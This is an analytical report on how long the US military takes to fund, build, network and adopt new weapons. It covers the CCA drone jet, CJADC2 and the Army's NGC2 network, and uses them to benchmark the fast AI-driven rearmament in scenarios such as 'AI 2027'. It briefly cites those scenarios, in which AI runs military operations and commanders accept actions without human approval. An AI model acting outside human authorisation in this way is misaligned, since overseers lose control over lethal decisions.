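| Route | Time limit in law or policy | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction (OT) agreement | No general limit | Prototypes, with production afterwards if they succeed |
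| Software pathway | A usable first release about a year after funding begins | Software with frequent updates |
| Urgent needs | Fielding within two years | Equipment that is ready or nearly ready |
| Middle-tier acquisition | Five years | Rapid prototypes, or production of proven designs |
| Reprogramming | No fixed limit; large moves wait for congressional committees | Paying for an unexpected purchase |

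The Army can introduce the planning AI fastest by offering it on a platform that already has network approval. If the laboratory already supplies GenAI.mil, a trial on unclassified data could begin in January 2028.

A new supplier would take longer. At the seven-week pace planned for Project Griffin, the Army could sign an OT agreement for the planning AI by late February 2028. It would need a research budget broad enough to cover the work, so that the AI didn't count as a new start. Under the software pathway, the first release would be due by about February 2029, 14 months after the AI appeared and eight months before the ordinary budget would provide any money.

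The fast routes can't fund large purchases. The House's fiscal 2027 bill limits the Pentagon's general transfer authority, its main yearly allowance for moving money between accounts, to $3 billion, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That would buy a lot of software, but it has to cover unexpected needs across the whole department, and every dollar comes out of another programme. A large force of autonomous weapons would cost tens of billions of dollars, plus the cost of the factories to build it.

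In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon hires OpenBrain through an other transaction (OT) agreement. Such an agreement could plausibly give the Pentagon access to a model, but it wouldn't pay for the missiles and drones that fill the arsenal by 2029. Congress would have to fund those outside the usual budget cycle.

Even the delivery times that the Pentagon's reformers are aiming for are longer than those in the scenarios. Their November 2025 strategy noted that the department has no fully funded pathway for delivering a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, within 24 months of a commander's request. That 24-month goal assumes commercial products that already exist.

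### How long major weapons take

The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes, 75 of which are major defence acquisition programmes. Of these major programmes, 43 had reached initial operational capability, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take 149 months on average. The remaining 15 had no published date.

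Initial operational capability usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it, so it comes early in fielding, long before the whole force has changed how it fights. The overall average of just over 12 years in Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is the time from the start of a programme to its first capability. The headline wrongly describes it as a delay.

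If the example were a new missile whose programme began in October 2029 and took the average 132 months, the first units would have it in October 2040. This is a poor forecast for a world with superhuman AI, because the average comes from ships, aircraft and missiles that people designed. Programme officials told GAO that the causes of delay included immature technology, software faults and poor test results. Superhuman AI could plausibly fix the first two much faster, and its designs would probably fail fewer tests. But it would still need a test range, and a shipyard that is years behind schedule would still need workers and steel.

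GAO also criticises fixing requirements years before a system is ready, which risks delivering weapons that are already obsolete. Rapid AI progress would make this worse, since a requirement based on the best model of 2027 could be out of date before the military signs the first contract.

Middle-tier acquisition, with its five-year limit, was supposed to be quicker. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on defence acquisitions, told Defense News that programmes increasingly use the route to finish developing technology, when it was meant for prototypes and early fielding. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," she said. The route worked for the F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, as the latest version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, and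 reached full-rate production within five years.

These findings partly support the scenarios. If a superintelligence gave the Pentagon designs that were ready to build, it would remove the main reason that programmes meant to be fast end up slow. But someone would still have to prove that the designs were ready. The successful case is also a modest change to a familiar aircraft.

Software programmes can be slow too. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling the Next Generation Operational Control System, the ground system for GPS satellites, after developers had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it. GAO had warned in 2019 that they weren't using feedback from its future operators, so the list of unsolved problems kept growing. Maven and GenAI.mil had users from early on, which may be why their histories are so different.

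### What reform has changed

In fiscal 2022, Congress set up a commission to study PPBE, the Pentagon's budgeting process (McGarry 2022, *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*). The commission's interim report made 13 recommendations for immediate action and outlined 10 possible larger changes (Harris 2023, *Capitol Hill commission urges overhaul of Pentagon budget planning*). Its final report, in 2024, proposed replacing PPBE with a new system. In January 2025, the Pentagon published a plan for carrying out reforms, but PPBE remains in place.

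One practical change is to combine small budget lines. Jamison (2026) reports in *Army Comptroller Marc Andersen Unveils Financial System Modernization Strategy* that the Army now has merged lines for drones, counter-drone systems and electronic warfare, and says this lets it deliver equipment faster. With a merged line, the Army can drop a disappointing drone and buy a better one without asking Congress to move the money. This would help the Army keep up with technology that changes within a budget year, though it wouldn't remove the 22-month wait for a larger budget.

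The Trump administration has concentrated on buying rules. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for software in weapon systems, and in April the President ordered a broader overhaul. Under the November strategy, officials are to manage related weapons as a portfolio so they can move effort from weak programmes to strong ones. Congress supported some of these changes in its fiscal 2026 defence law.

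In a September 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg called for wider use of OT agreements and for commercial accounting rules to replace many of the government's own. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Moves to Shift Contractor Accounting to Commercial Standards*, officials had 45 days to set up a process for deciding whether a product counts as commercial. Each decision should take no more than 15 working days after a complete request.

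There is little evidence yet that the reforms save time. The average time to deliver a first capability rose in GAO's July 2026 assessment, but the assessment used mostly 2025 data, so it can't show the effect of the newest orders. In December, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* compared the services' reform plans with the methods of leading companies. The plans gave more people a say in portfolio decisions, but they didn't fully adopt development in repeated short cycles or let portfolio managers make their own trade-offs, partly because the services were reluctant to hand over that power.

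The services also had trouble integrating requirements, budgets and purchasing, which they have historically handled separately. Most of the programmes GAO surveyed were not replacing the acquisition staff they had lost, so fewer people have to carry out the reforms while still running the existing system.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon's drone funding request is a good test of how fast its budget can grow. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), set up in 2025, took over from Replicator, an earlier effort to field thousands of cheap drones. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026), about 240 times as much.

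Nearly all of the increase depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration's separate $350 billion reconciliation request includes $53.6 billion for drone production. If that figure and the DAWG's total describe the same plan, about $1 billion of the DAWG's money is in the ordinary budget.

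The House Appropriations Committee's bill gave the DAWG $1 billion. The committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 and called the use of reconciliation for major purchases "risky and uncoordinated", as MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports. In November, Senate Republicans released a draft with an additional $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, which doesn't give a total. Even if the $3 billion is added to the House's $1 billion, the group would get about 7% of the request.

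Neither bill had become law by early December, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so the administration will lose the majorities it needs to pass the money through reconciliation. The continuing resolution presumably holds the DAWG near last year's rate of about $19 million a month, compared with around $4.5 billion a month under the full request.

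Both congressional committees proposed spending much more on drones than in fiscal 2026, but they objected to paying for long-term needs with one-off money. A government that expected a rival to build superhuman weapons within months might settle that dispute much faster. In 2025 Congress approved roughly $150 billion in extra defence money through reconciliation.

Spending the money took longer. Almost a year after that law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the $150 billion, a pace the Senate Appropriations Committee called slower than normal. That half is still more than the whole DAWG request, so the Pentagon can sign very large contracts within a year of getting the money, though factories then have to deliver what it ordered.

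The stalled request also includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, so a failed reconciliation vote could delay both the drones and the secure computers needed for classified training.

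## How long does an autonomous combat aircraft take to field?

Maven and GenAI.mil are software that people use on ordinary screens. The best public benchmark for AI that needs a new weapon built around it is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed US Air Force jet meant to fly with crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and missiles, and take risks in a pilot's place. The Air Force chose two designs in April 2024 and plans to have an operational force by the end of the decade, a little under six years later. That would be more than nine years after August 2020, when an AI first beat a fighter pilot in a public series of simulated dogfights.

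### From the simulator to the production line

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the 2020 contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. The winning AI, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an Air Force F-16 pilot five to nil. The conditions suited the AI because the two sides fought at close range with guns only, and the simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which real sensors can't do.

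In December 2022, AI pilots flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board in case the software failed. Moving the same basic task from a simulator into the air had taken 37 months. Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, now supplies software for the CCA.

The table shows the main dates. Those after 2026 are plans.

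| Date | Event | Months from the choice of designs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | AI beats a pilot in simulated dogfights | 44 before |
| September 2023 | AI in the X-62A fights a crewed F-16 | 7 before |
| January 2024 | Five companies get initial CCA contracts | 3 before |
| April 2024 | Air Force chooses Anduril and General Atomics | 0 |
| August 2025 | General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flies | 16 |
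| October 2025 | Anduril's YFQ-44A first flies | 18 |
| June 2026 | Air Force orders both into production | 26 |
| Summer 2027 | Air Force picks a main software supplier | About 39 |
| End of 2029 | More than 150 aircraft bought | 68 |
| 2032 | At least 500 in service | 93 to 104 |

In Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026), Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that going from contract to first flight in fewer than 18 months was "almost unheard of in aircraft development". General Atomics did it in that time, and Anduril was also quick, taking slightly more than 18 months. The production decision came four months early, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The long-term goal is about 1,000 aircraft.

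The CCA programme's first contracts came 71 months before the end of 2029. That is a little over half the 132 months that major programmes took on average to reach initial capability in GAO's July 2026 assessment. The assessment has no separate entry for the CCA, so the programme's dates come from the Air Force and the manufacturers. Many programmes slip in the last few years of their schedules. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years of development.

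### Where the time went

The work falls into five parts, most of which ran at the same time.

| Part | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe design | Contract in April 2024 to first flights in 2025 | 16 to 18 months, plus earlier work |
| Autonomy software | August 2020 to the choice of supplier in summer 2027 | About 7 years |
| Ground and flight testing | Spring 2025, still under way in December 2026 | About 20 months so far |
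| Production | Under way by June 2026; first 150 by the end of 2029 | About 42 months |
| Learning to use the aircraft | Exercises from at least April 2026 to the end of 2029 | About 44 months |

Airframe design looks quick partly because both companies started with existing designs. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) explains that Anduril got its design by buying a small North Carolina company, Blue Force Technologies, in September 2023. General Atomics based its bid on the experimental XQ-67A, which first flew two months before the April 2024 contract. So it took 16 to 18 months to turn an existing design into a flying prototype, and a new kind of aircraft would probably take longer.

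Software has taken longest. Winning a dogfight is only a small part of what a CCA has to do. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put outside companies' autonomy software on both prototypes, using a common government-owned architecture. The architecture separates the software from the airframe, so the service can change one without redesigning the other (Air Force Times, *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, 2026). Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are now competing in two six-month rounds to become the main supplier.

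After basic flight tests, the Air Force flew a YFQ-44A with an inert missile in February 2026 to check how the aircraft handled the load. In July it launched a missile at a simulated target. Some faults found in testing are mundane. According to *The Loyal Wingman Arrives* (2026), an unofficial blog post, General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A just after take-off in April because of an autopilot error about the aircraft's weight and balance.

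When the Air Force ordered production that June, no CCA had yet launched a missile or joined a large exercise, and the competition for the main software contract was only starting. Ordering before these steps were complete saved a lot of time, but if a later test finds a serious fault, the Air Force may have to modify aircraft it has already bought, as it did with the F-35.

The companies took some of the risk themselves. General Atomics' *FQ-42 Vengeance Finds New Home at Creech Air Force Base* (2026) says production is under way on the company's own money "as government funding plans mature". The fiscal 2027 request, which Congress has yet to pass, is the first to include money to buy CCAs, with $996.5 million for aircraft and $1.37 billion for more development. But the Air Force's fiscal 2025 request had already projected $1.65 billion for the CCA in fiscal 2027. A weapon that a superintelligence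 invented without warning would not already be in the budget plan.

### The unit that works out how to use it

The Air Force gave the CCA to a squadron-sized Experimental Operations Unit long before the aircraft was ready for combat. In April 2026 the unit flew several sorties at Edwards Air Force Base in California to practise operating and supplying the aircraft in places an enemy might attack, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme*. This gave the Air Force an early start on integration, which would otherwise be a separate stage.

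The unit still has far to go. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that four CCAs left Nevada for Florida at the start of December 2026 to join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had called it a tentative first step into "an actual force integration". He hoped to learn whether the radios and buttons work properly and to build pilots' trust in the aircraft, which he considers just as valuable.

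Even the roughly 1,785-mile trip was a test. Federal rules restrict where uncrewed aircraft can fly, so the Air Force needed clearances, and crewed planes almost certainly went along. The CCAs can't currently refuel in the air. In a war the military could ignore some of the airspace rules, but it would still have to move the aircraft to bases within range of the enemy and maintain them there.

Air Force officials expect most CCA training to be virtual, according to the Congressional Research Service, so pilots may learn much of the job without flying the real aircraft. Virtual training would reduce wear on the aircraft and might let thousands of people practise at once. Superhuman AI could then help by building better simulators. It would be harder to simulate the ground crews' work of fuelling, arming and repairing hundreds of jets at scattered airfields.

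### What the aircraft can do by itself

The Air Force calls the CCA semi-autonomous. In the February 2026 test, an operator switched on the autonomy software from a ground console and sent the YFQ-42A mission-level commands for more than four hours. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that General Atomics has also tested automatic take-off and landing.

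By October a fighter pilot could direct a CCA from the air. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes a demonstration in which an F-22 pilot made the higher-level tactical decisions and sent broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The Air Force hasn't disclosed the manoeuvres, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, so it is hard to judge how autonomously the software acted.

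Later that month, several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Shield AI, whose Hivemind software controlled the CCAs, did not say how many took part.

People also decide when to shoot. For the July missile launch, Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the strike. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), from an investment site, says the Air Force has confirmed that only a human can release a weapon. This restriction is partly a policy choice, so it doesn't show that the software couldn't make the decision.

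A CCA today can fly itself, hold formation and turn an order into a series of manoeuvres. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI designs and pilots armies of drones, and senior officers accept operations without human approval. Nothing the Air Force has published about the CCA describes anything close to that. Even if the programme stays on schedule, it will produce a few hundred aircraft that take orders from people, so its timeline is a generous benchmark for fielding the more autonomous weapons in the scenarios.

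### What a superhuman designer could speed up

The CCA may also be too slow a benchmark for other reasons. It is a jet that carries air-to-air missiles, and small drones like Ukraine's reach units much sooner. Peacetime programmes also rarely get all the money and test ranges they could use. A superhuman designer could produce a better airframe in less time, write the autonomy software, and run enough simulations to catch many faults before the first flight.

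Testing would be harder to speed up. Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Even if an AI wrote the update in a minute, the team would still need hours to prepare the aircraft, fly it and collect the data. A superhuman AI could choose more informative test flights, and more prototypes would allow more flights a day, but someone would have to build those prototypes first. Some faults appear only in bad weather or after many hours of flight.

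Building a factory also takes time. Anduril announced its Ohio plant in January 2025, and the first YFQ-44A came off the line there about 18 months later, on 27 July 2026 (Stassis 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). In the race ending of *AI 2027*, large stocks of new weapons exist 13 to 21 months after superintelligence arrives, which is about as long as Anduril took to go from announcing one plant to producing the first aircraft there.

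Once the plants are running, capacity is less of a problem for an order of this size. Anduril says its line can already deliver up to 150 aircraft a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*, and General Atomics says it can deliver six a month. Together they could deliver up to 222 a year and build the first 150 in about eight months. The Air Force plans to take until the end of 2029, so if these claims are right, money and testing are limiting production more than the factories are. The same two lines would take 45 years to build a force of 10,000, however.

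A rough calculation shows how much time a superhuman AI designer might save. The CCA took about 12 months from contract to ground tests, and another 14 to the production decision. If the AI cut the first period to three months, testing took as long as before, and existing plants running at full capacity then took eight months to build the first 150 aircraft, they would be ready after 3 + 14 + 8 = 25 months. Starting production during testing, as the CCA programme did, could cut this to perhaps 17 or 18 months, at the risk of building 150 aircraft with the same fault. These estimates exclude the time pilots and ground crews need to learn to use the aircraft.

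The quickest route would be to put superhuman software on existing CCAs, which the common architecture is supposed to allow. Integration would still take time. Anduril worked with Shield AI for several months before it was ready to fly Shield AI's software on the YFQ-44A. If deliveries run evenly from July 2026 to the end of 2029, the Air Force will also have only about 60 CCAs in December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*.

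## How long does it take to connect a military's sensors, commanders and weapons?

Better software on a combat aircraft can only use data from the aircraft's own sensors and from other units. An AI that runs a whole operation depends far more on links between units. It needs data from many sensors in formats it can combine, secure connections that survive jamming, and a way to send orders in a form that weapons can process.

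In 2019 the Pentagon began an effort to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). It was known as JADC2 until 2023, when allies became part of the plan. After seven years, some commands have useful connections between some systems, and the Army hopes to finish equipping its divisions and corps in 2032.

### Following one missile

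Suppose an Army radar detects a cruise missile flying towards an air base. A Navy ship is tracking the same missile, and an Air Force fighter is close enough to shoot it down. Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) uses a similar example and explains that operators now lose minutes passing such a warning between services by radio.

The radar's report has to travel by radio, cable or satellite, and the enemy will probably try to cut or jam all of them. Links that work in training may fail under attack, so the network needs other routes.

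Every machine that receives the report must then interpret it the same way. The radar and the ship each give a position, a speed and a time. If their clocks or coordinates differ slightly, the software may count one missile as two and waste an interceptor, or merge two missiles into one and miss the second.

To choose who should fire, the AI also needs facts about its own side, such as which fighters are in the air, how many missiles each has left and whether a friendly aircraft is in the way. Different organisations hold those facts, at different levels of secrecy. The order must then reach the fighter in a format its computer can read, with proof that it comes from someone authorised to give it. Finally, a sensor has to report whether the shot hit. A better model mostly improves the choice of who fires, one of many steps.

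In today's operations centres, people transfer data between many systems by hand. GAO's April 2025 audit, *Defense Command and Control*, describes "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read several screens and type the data into another system. Maven, which serves as CJADC2's software layer for many commands, has reduced this work but not ended it. The Pentagon acknowledges in its modernisation strategy that its organisations can't use AI effectively on the data that reaches these centres.

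### From 2019 to a first version

The Air Force's part of the effort was the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). The service first planned it as a successor to the E-8 JSTARS, an aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, and later turned it into a network linking many sensors and weapons. In 2020 GAO told the Air Force to decide what ABMS should do and what it would cost. By early 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force had defined two pieces of it, including a link between the F-35 fighter and command centres.

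Planning for the whole department also took years. The Pentagon set up a coordinating team in January 2020. GAO dates the strategy and implementation plan to March 2022, but earlier versions must have existed, because officials compared them with military requirements in July 2021. In January 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon still hadn't defined which existing systems would contribute to the effort.

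In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced a "minimum viable capability", or first basic version, of CJADC2. *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* (Clark, 2024) describes it as a combination of software, data integration and new ways of operating across domains. Hicks called it fast and extremely reliable but wouldn't reveal where it was or what it was for, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon achieves minimum viable version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (2024).

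Outsiders therefore couldn't check the claim, and reporters disagreed about what she had announced. AFCEA's *CJADC2 Deployment Confirmed, Details Classified* treats the system as deployed, while Breaking Defense's *First version of all-service battle network is ‘real and ready now’* reports that budget gridlock was blocking deployment. Both could be right if one command had the system and the others were waiting for money.

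Eight months after the announcement, the coordinating team published a list of 12 functions that connected systems should perform, such as tracking a target across domains and sharing data with allies. The original aim of connecting "every sensor to every shooter" had lost support by then, and a senior Air Force official told GAO that people largely saw it as unrealistic and unhelpful.

Counting from 2019 probably understates the lag, because the Pentagon had tried before. GAO's 1998 *Defense Information Superiority* reviewed plans for a joint tactical radio and a common architecture for command and intelligence systems. It warned that the Pentagon might need many years of concerted effort.

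### No way to measure progress

The Pentagon requested over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal 2025, but GAO found that it had no framework to guide the spending or track progress. GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, and several commands couldn't explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. GAO lists eight commands with data systems or projects of their own. Nobody can say how much of CJADC2 is complete, because the Pentagon never set measurable goals for it.

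GAO recommended a framework with clear guidance, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a plan to deal with the main obstacles. As of July 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open. The Air Force now describes its share as a Battle Network of roughly 50 programs of record, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Accelerating Decision Advantage Across Air & Space*, which promoted an industry event.

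Small efforts have gone much faster. The Pentagon's AI office runs experiments about every three months with live data on real networks. US Central Command told GAO that methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. Another experiment joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see the supply problems in a proposed operation. Planners previously had to combine documents and slides from separate offices.

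The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed 62 software updates during ten months of a deployment, but it told GAO that other units would struggle to copy its methods without written guidelines. This suggests that connecting two systems for one commander can take months, and that much of the delay comes from repeating that work across hundreds of systems with different owners.

### The Army's new network

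Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's attempt to replace its battlefield network. It has four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of servers and other computers. The data layer gives every program a common source of information, and the application layer contains the tools that soldiers use.

The Army has developed NGC2 quickly. It tested a version with one battalion in March 2025, then gave Anduril a $100 million other transaction agreement to build one for a division (Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*). Lockheed Martin built a rival version for a second division. In June 2026, after ten months of exercises with both, the Army chose a common data layer led by Anduril (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline*). In July 2026, 16 months after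 the battalion test, about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a mock battle in the Mojave Desert.

Officials called the exercise a success, but DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that hardware overheated and connections failed fairly often. Soldiers kept some antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some troops also kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

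The exercises provide less evidence of how well the network withstands jamming. The 4th Infantry Division faced cyber and electromagnetic attacks in May 2026, but Army evaluators of a test early that year noted that they hadn't stressed the transport layer to its full capacity. An enemy such as China would presumably try much harder to disrupt the network.

Getting NGC2 to the rest of the Army will take longer than building it. In September 2026 III Armored Corps began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers, but not the data and application layers (Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The new layers replace a network the Army started fielding in 2004. I Corps was due to start receiving all four layers in October.

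The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found no schedule beyond fiscal 2027 for which units will get it when, and no estimate of the total cost. If current plans hold, four of the 15 units will have the full system by September 2027. Officials have talked of equipping two units a year, which would bring the total to 14 by the deadline. Later units may well go faster than the first two divisions, as officials expect, but each will need money, and equipping the 4th Infantry Division cost over $1 billion. In the final fiscal 2026 defence authorisation bill, Congress held back half of NGC2's money until the Army supplied more detailed plans (Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*).

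### The security warning

Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning its contract. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, warned in an internal memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The Army hadn't assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that needed assessment.

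An AI running operations would make these faults more dangerous. An intruder who altered the radar's report might cause the AI to fire at the wrong aircraft, and without a log, investigators would struggle to find out why.

Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the company had dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army also said it had mitigated the risks.

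Axios reports that by August 2026 the Army was scanning the code of every application, both before it joined the network and while it was in use, and had excluded vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off. These accounts come from the Army itself, and its evaluators still planned to review the system's vulnerabilities in later tests. The Army kept developing NGC2 while it fixed the faults, so the warning doesn't seem to have stopped the programme for long.

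### Technical and organisational delays

The table lists the main causes of delay. The last column is a rough judgement of how much an AI that writes excellent software would help with each.

| Cause | Type | Example | Help from AI-written software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible formats | Technical | Services built systems to their own requirements | A lot |
| Weak links and hardware | Technical | Antennas overheated in the Mojave | Some, through better routing |
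| Security flaws | Technical, then official approval | Over 200 possible flaws in one application | A lot with repairs, less with approval |
| Proprietary interfaces | Commercial | A contractor controls how other software connects | Some, if the contractor agrees |
| Classification | Organisational | Allies can't read a secret database needed for joint work | Little |
| Separate budgets | Organisational | Services put their own projects before joint ones | Little |
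| Missing agreements | Organisational | Two allies haven't agreed to share data | Little |

Officials from the commands and services told GAO that moving data between classification levels causes some of the longest delays. An agency with the authority to label its data secret may lack the authority to move it to another network. Neither the CJADC2 team nor the Pentagon's AI office can change these rules. Intelligence agencies have their own data standards and often don't share their data with the wider department at all.

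Sharing data with allies adds further restrictions. The United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but it can't put them in the same data-sharing network unless they also have an agreement with each other.

Some of the technical problems have organisational causes. Separate budgets let each service buy systems that met its own needs, and engineers now have to translate between those systems.

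### Could AI write the connections itself?

A superhuman programmer would probably help most with this work. Osborn (2026) explains in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* that engineers already build gateways that translate between incompatible formats. An AI might write and test hundreds of these gateways in the time a human team needs for one. It could also look for the kind of flaws that Chiulli found.

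But software is a small part of the cost of NGC2. Of the $3.3 billion that the Army requested for it in fiscal 2026, 89% was for transport and infrastructure, so the Army would have saved only about 11% if AI had made the data and application layers free. Costs are only a loose guide to time, but the official in charge, Joe Welch, also told DefenseScoop that it is harder to provide front-line units with radios and small computers than to provide higher headquarters with data and applications.

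An AI also needs permission to access the military's data. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, describes its data as "siloed in all these different places" (GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*). An AI can write a program in minutes to read a database, but the database's owner still decides whether to run it. A president who thought a war was imminent could overrule most American owners in a day. Organisational causes of delay may therefore be the slowest to remove in peacetime but the quickest in an emergency, when radios would still have to be manufactured.

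An AI could also avoid much of the work of connecting systems by taking over the manual copying of data between screens, which it could do faster than any analyst. But it would need permission to carry information between networks, which classification rules restrict, and it wouldn't help a unit whose radio had failed.

The scenarios leave little time to install the hardware. At a pace of two units a year, only about six of the Army's 15 divisions and corps would have the full NGC2 system by September 2028, shortly after AI takes over military operations in *AI 2027* and *Hot War*. An AI could still command the others through older networks, but with less data and longer delays.

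The new robot army in *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem because it could use one data format from the start. It would still need communication links that survive jamming. If it fought beside the existing forces, it would also depend on the older networks to know where those forces were.

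## How long do doctrine, training, testing and command take to change?

Once a unit has a new system and a network to run it on, people still have to test it, learn it and change how they fight. Training a drone pilot takes from a few days to more than a year. Testing can take much longer. One uncrewed Navy helicopter became operational six years after its first flight. Changing how a force fights is slower still. The US Army first paired helicopters with drones in combat in 2006, and 19 years later it abandoned its main programme for doing so. If superhuman AI did the learning, much of the training time could disappear, but testing and reorganising would be harder to speed up.

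### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, studied these delays for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in August 2026, using autonomous drones as his case study. He drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. He attributes the delays to eight barriers, which often overlap.

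| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models small enough for a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Faster progress, though the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 an Army aviation general feared that more drones would take money from crewed aircraft | Lasts through the early stages, then gives way |
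| Bureaucratic processes | One office bought the Switchblade drone's airframe and another its munition | Mostly clears quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force retiring an ageing drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing parts stay missing |
| Testing and evaluation | An urgently needed helicopter spent six years in development and assessment | Shorter, with a minimum standard of safety |
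| Integration | Helicopter crews were too busy to manage a drone as well | Still very complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals speed up; commanders keep their authority |

Steckler concludes that a total war with an opponent such as China would reduce most of the barriers, but not all. He also warns that by then it might be too late, because a force can't redesign its doctrine, units and supply chains while it is fighting.

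These are an experienced officer's judgements, and he doesn't estimate how many months each barrier adds. He considers drones one of the hardest uses of military AI, so software on its own should spread faster. He is also writing about AI that assists people or that people learn to operate, while the scenarios describe much more capable AI.

### Equipment that arrives before the doctrine

The Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones began well in Iraq in 2006, when a unit called Task Force ODIN teamed its drones with Apache attack helicopters. A.T. Ball, the retired colonel who commanded the aviation brigade, told Steckler that the pairing raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The task force kept changing its hardware and software and gave each job to whichever aircraft suited it.

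The rest of Army aviation didn't build on this. From 2014 the Army put Shadow drones under the same command as Apaches, mainly as a stopgap after it retired an old scout helicopter. The Shadow was familiar, and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed.

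The Army kept the programme going until 2025 anyway. Steckler blames a culture that promotes officers who persist and report success, and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. In 2021 the Army named his own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

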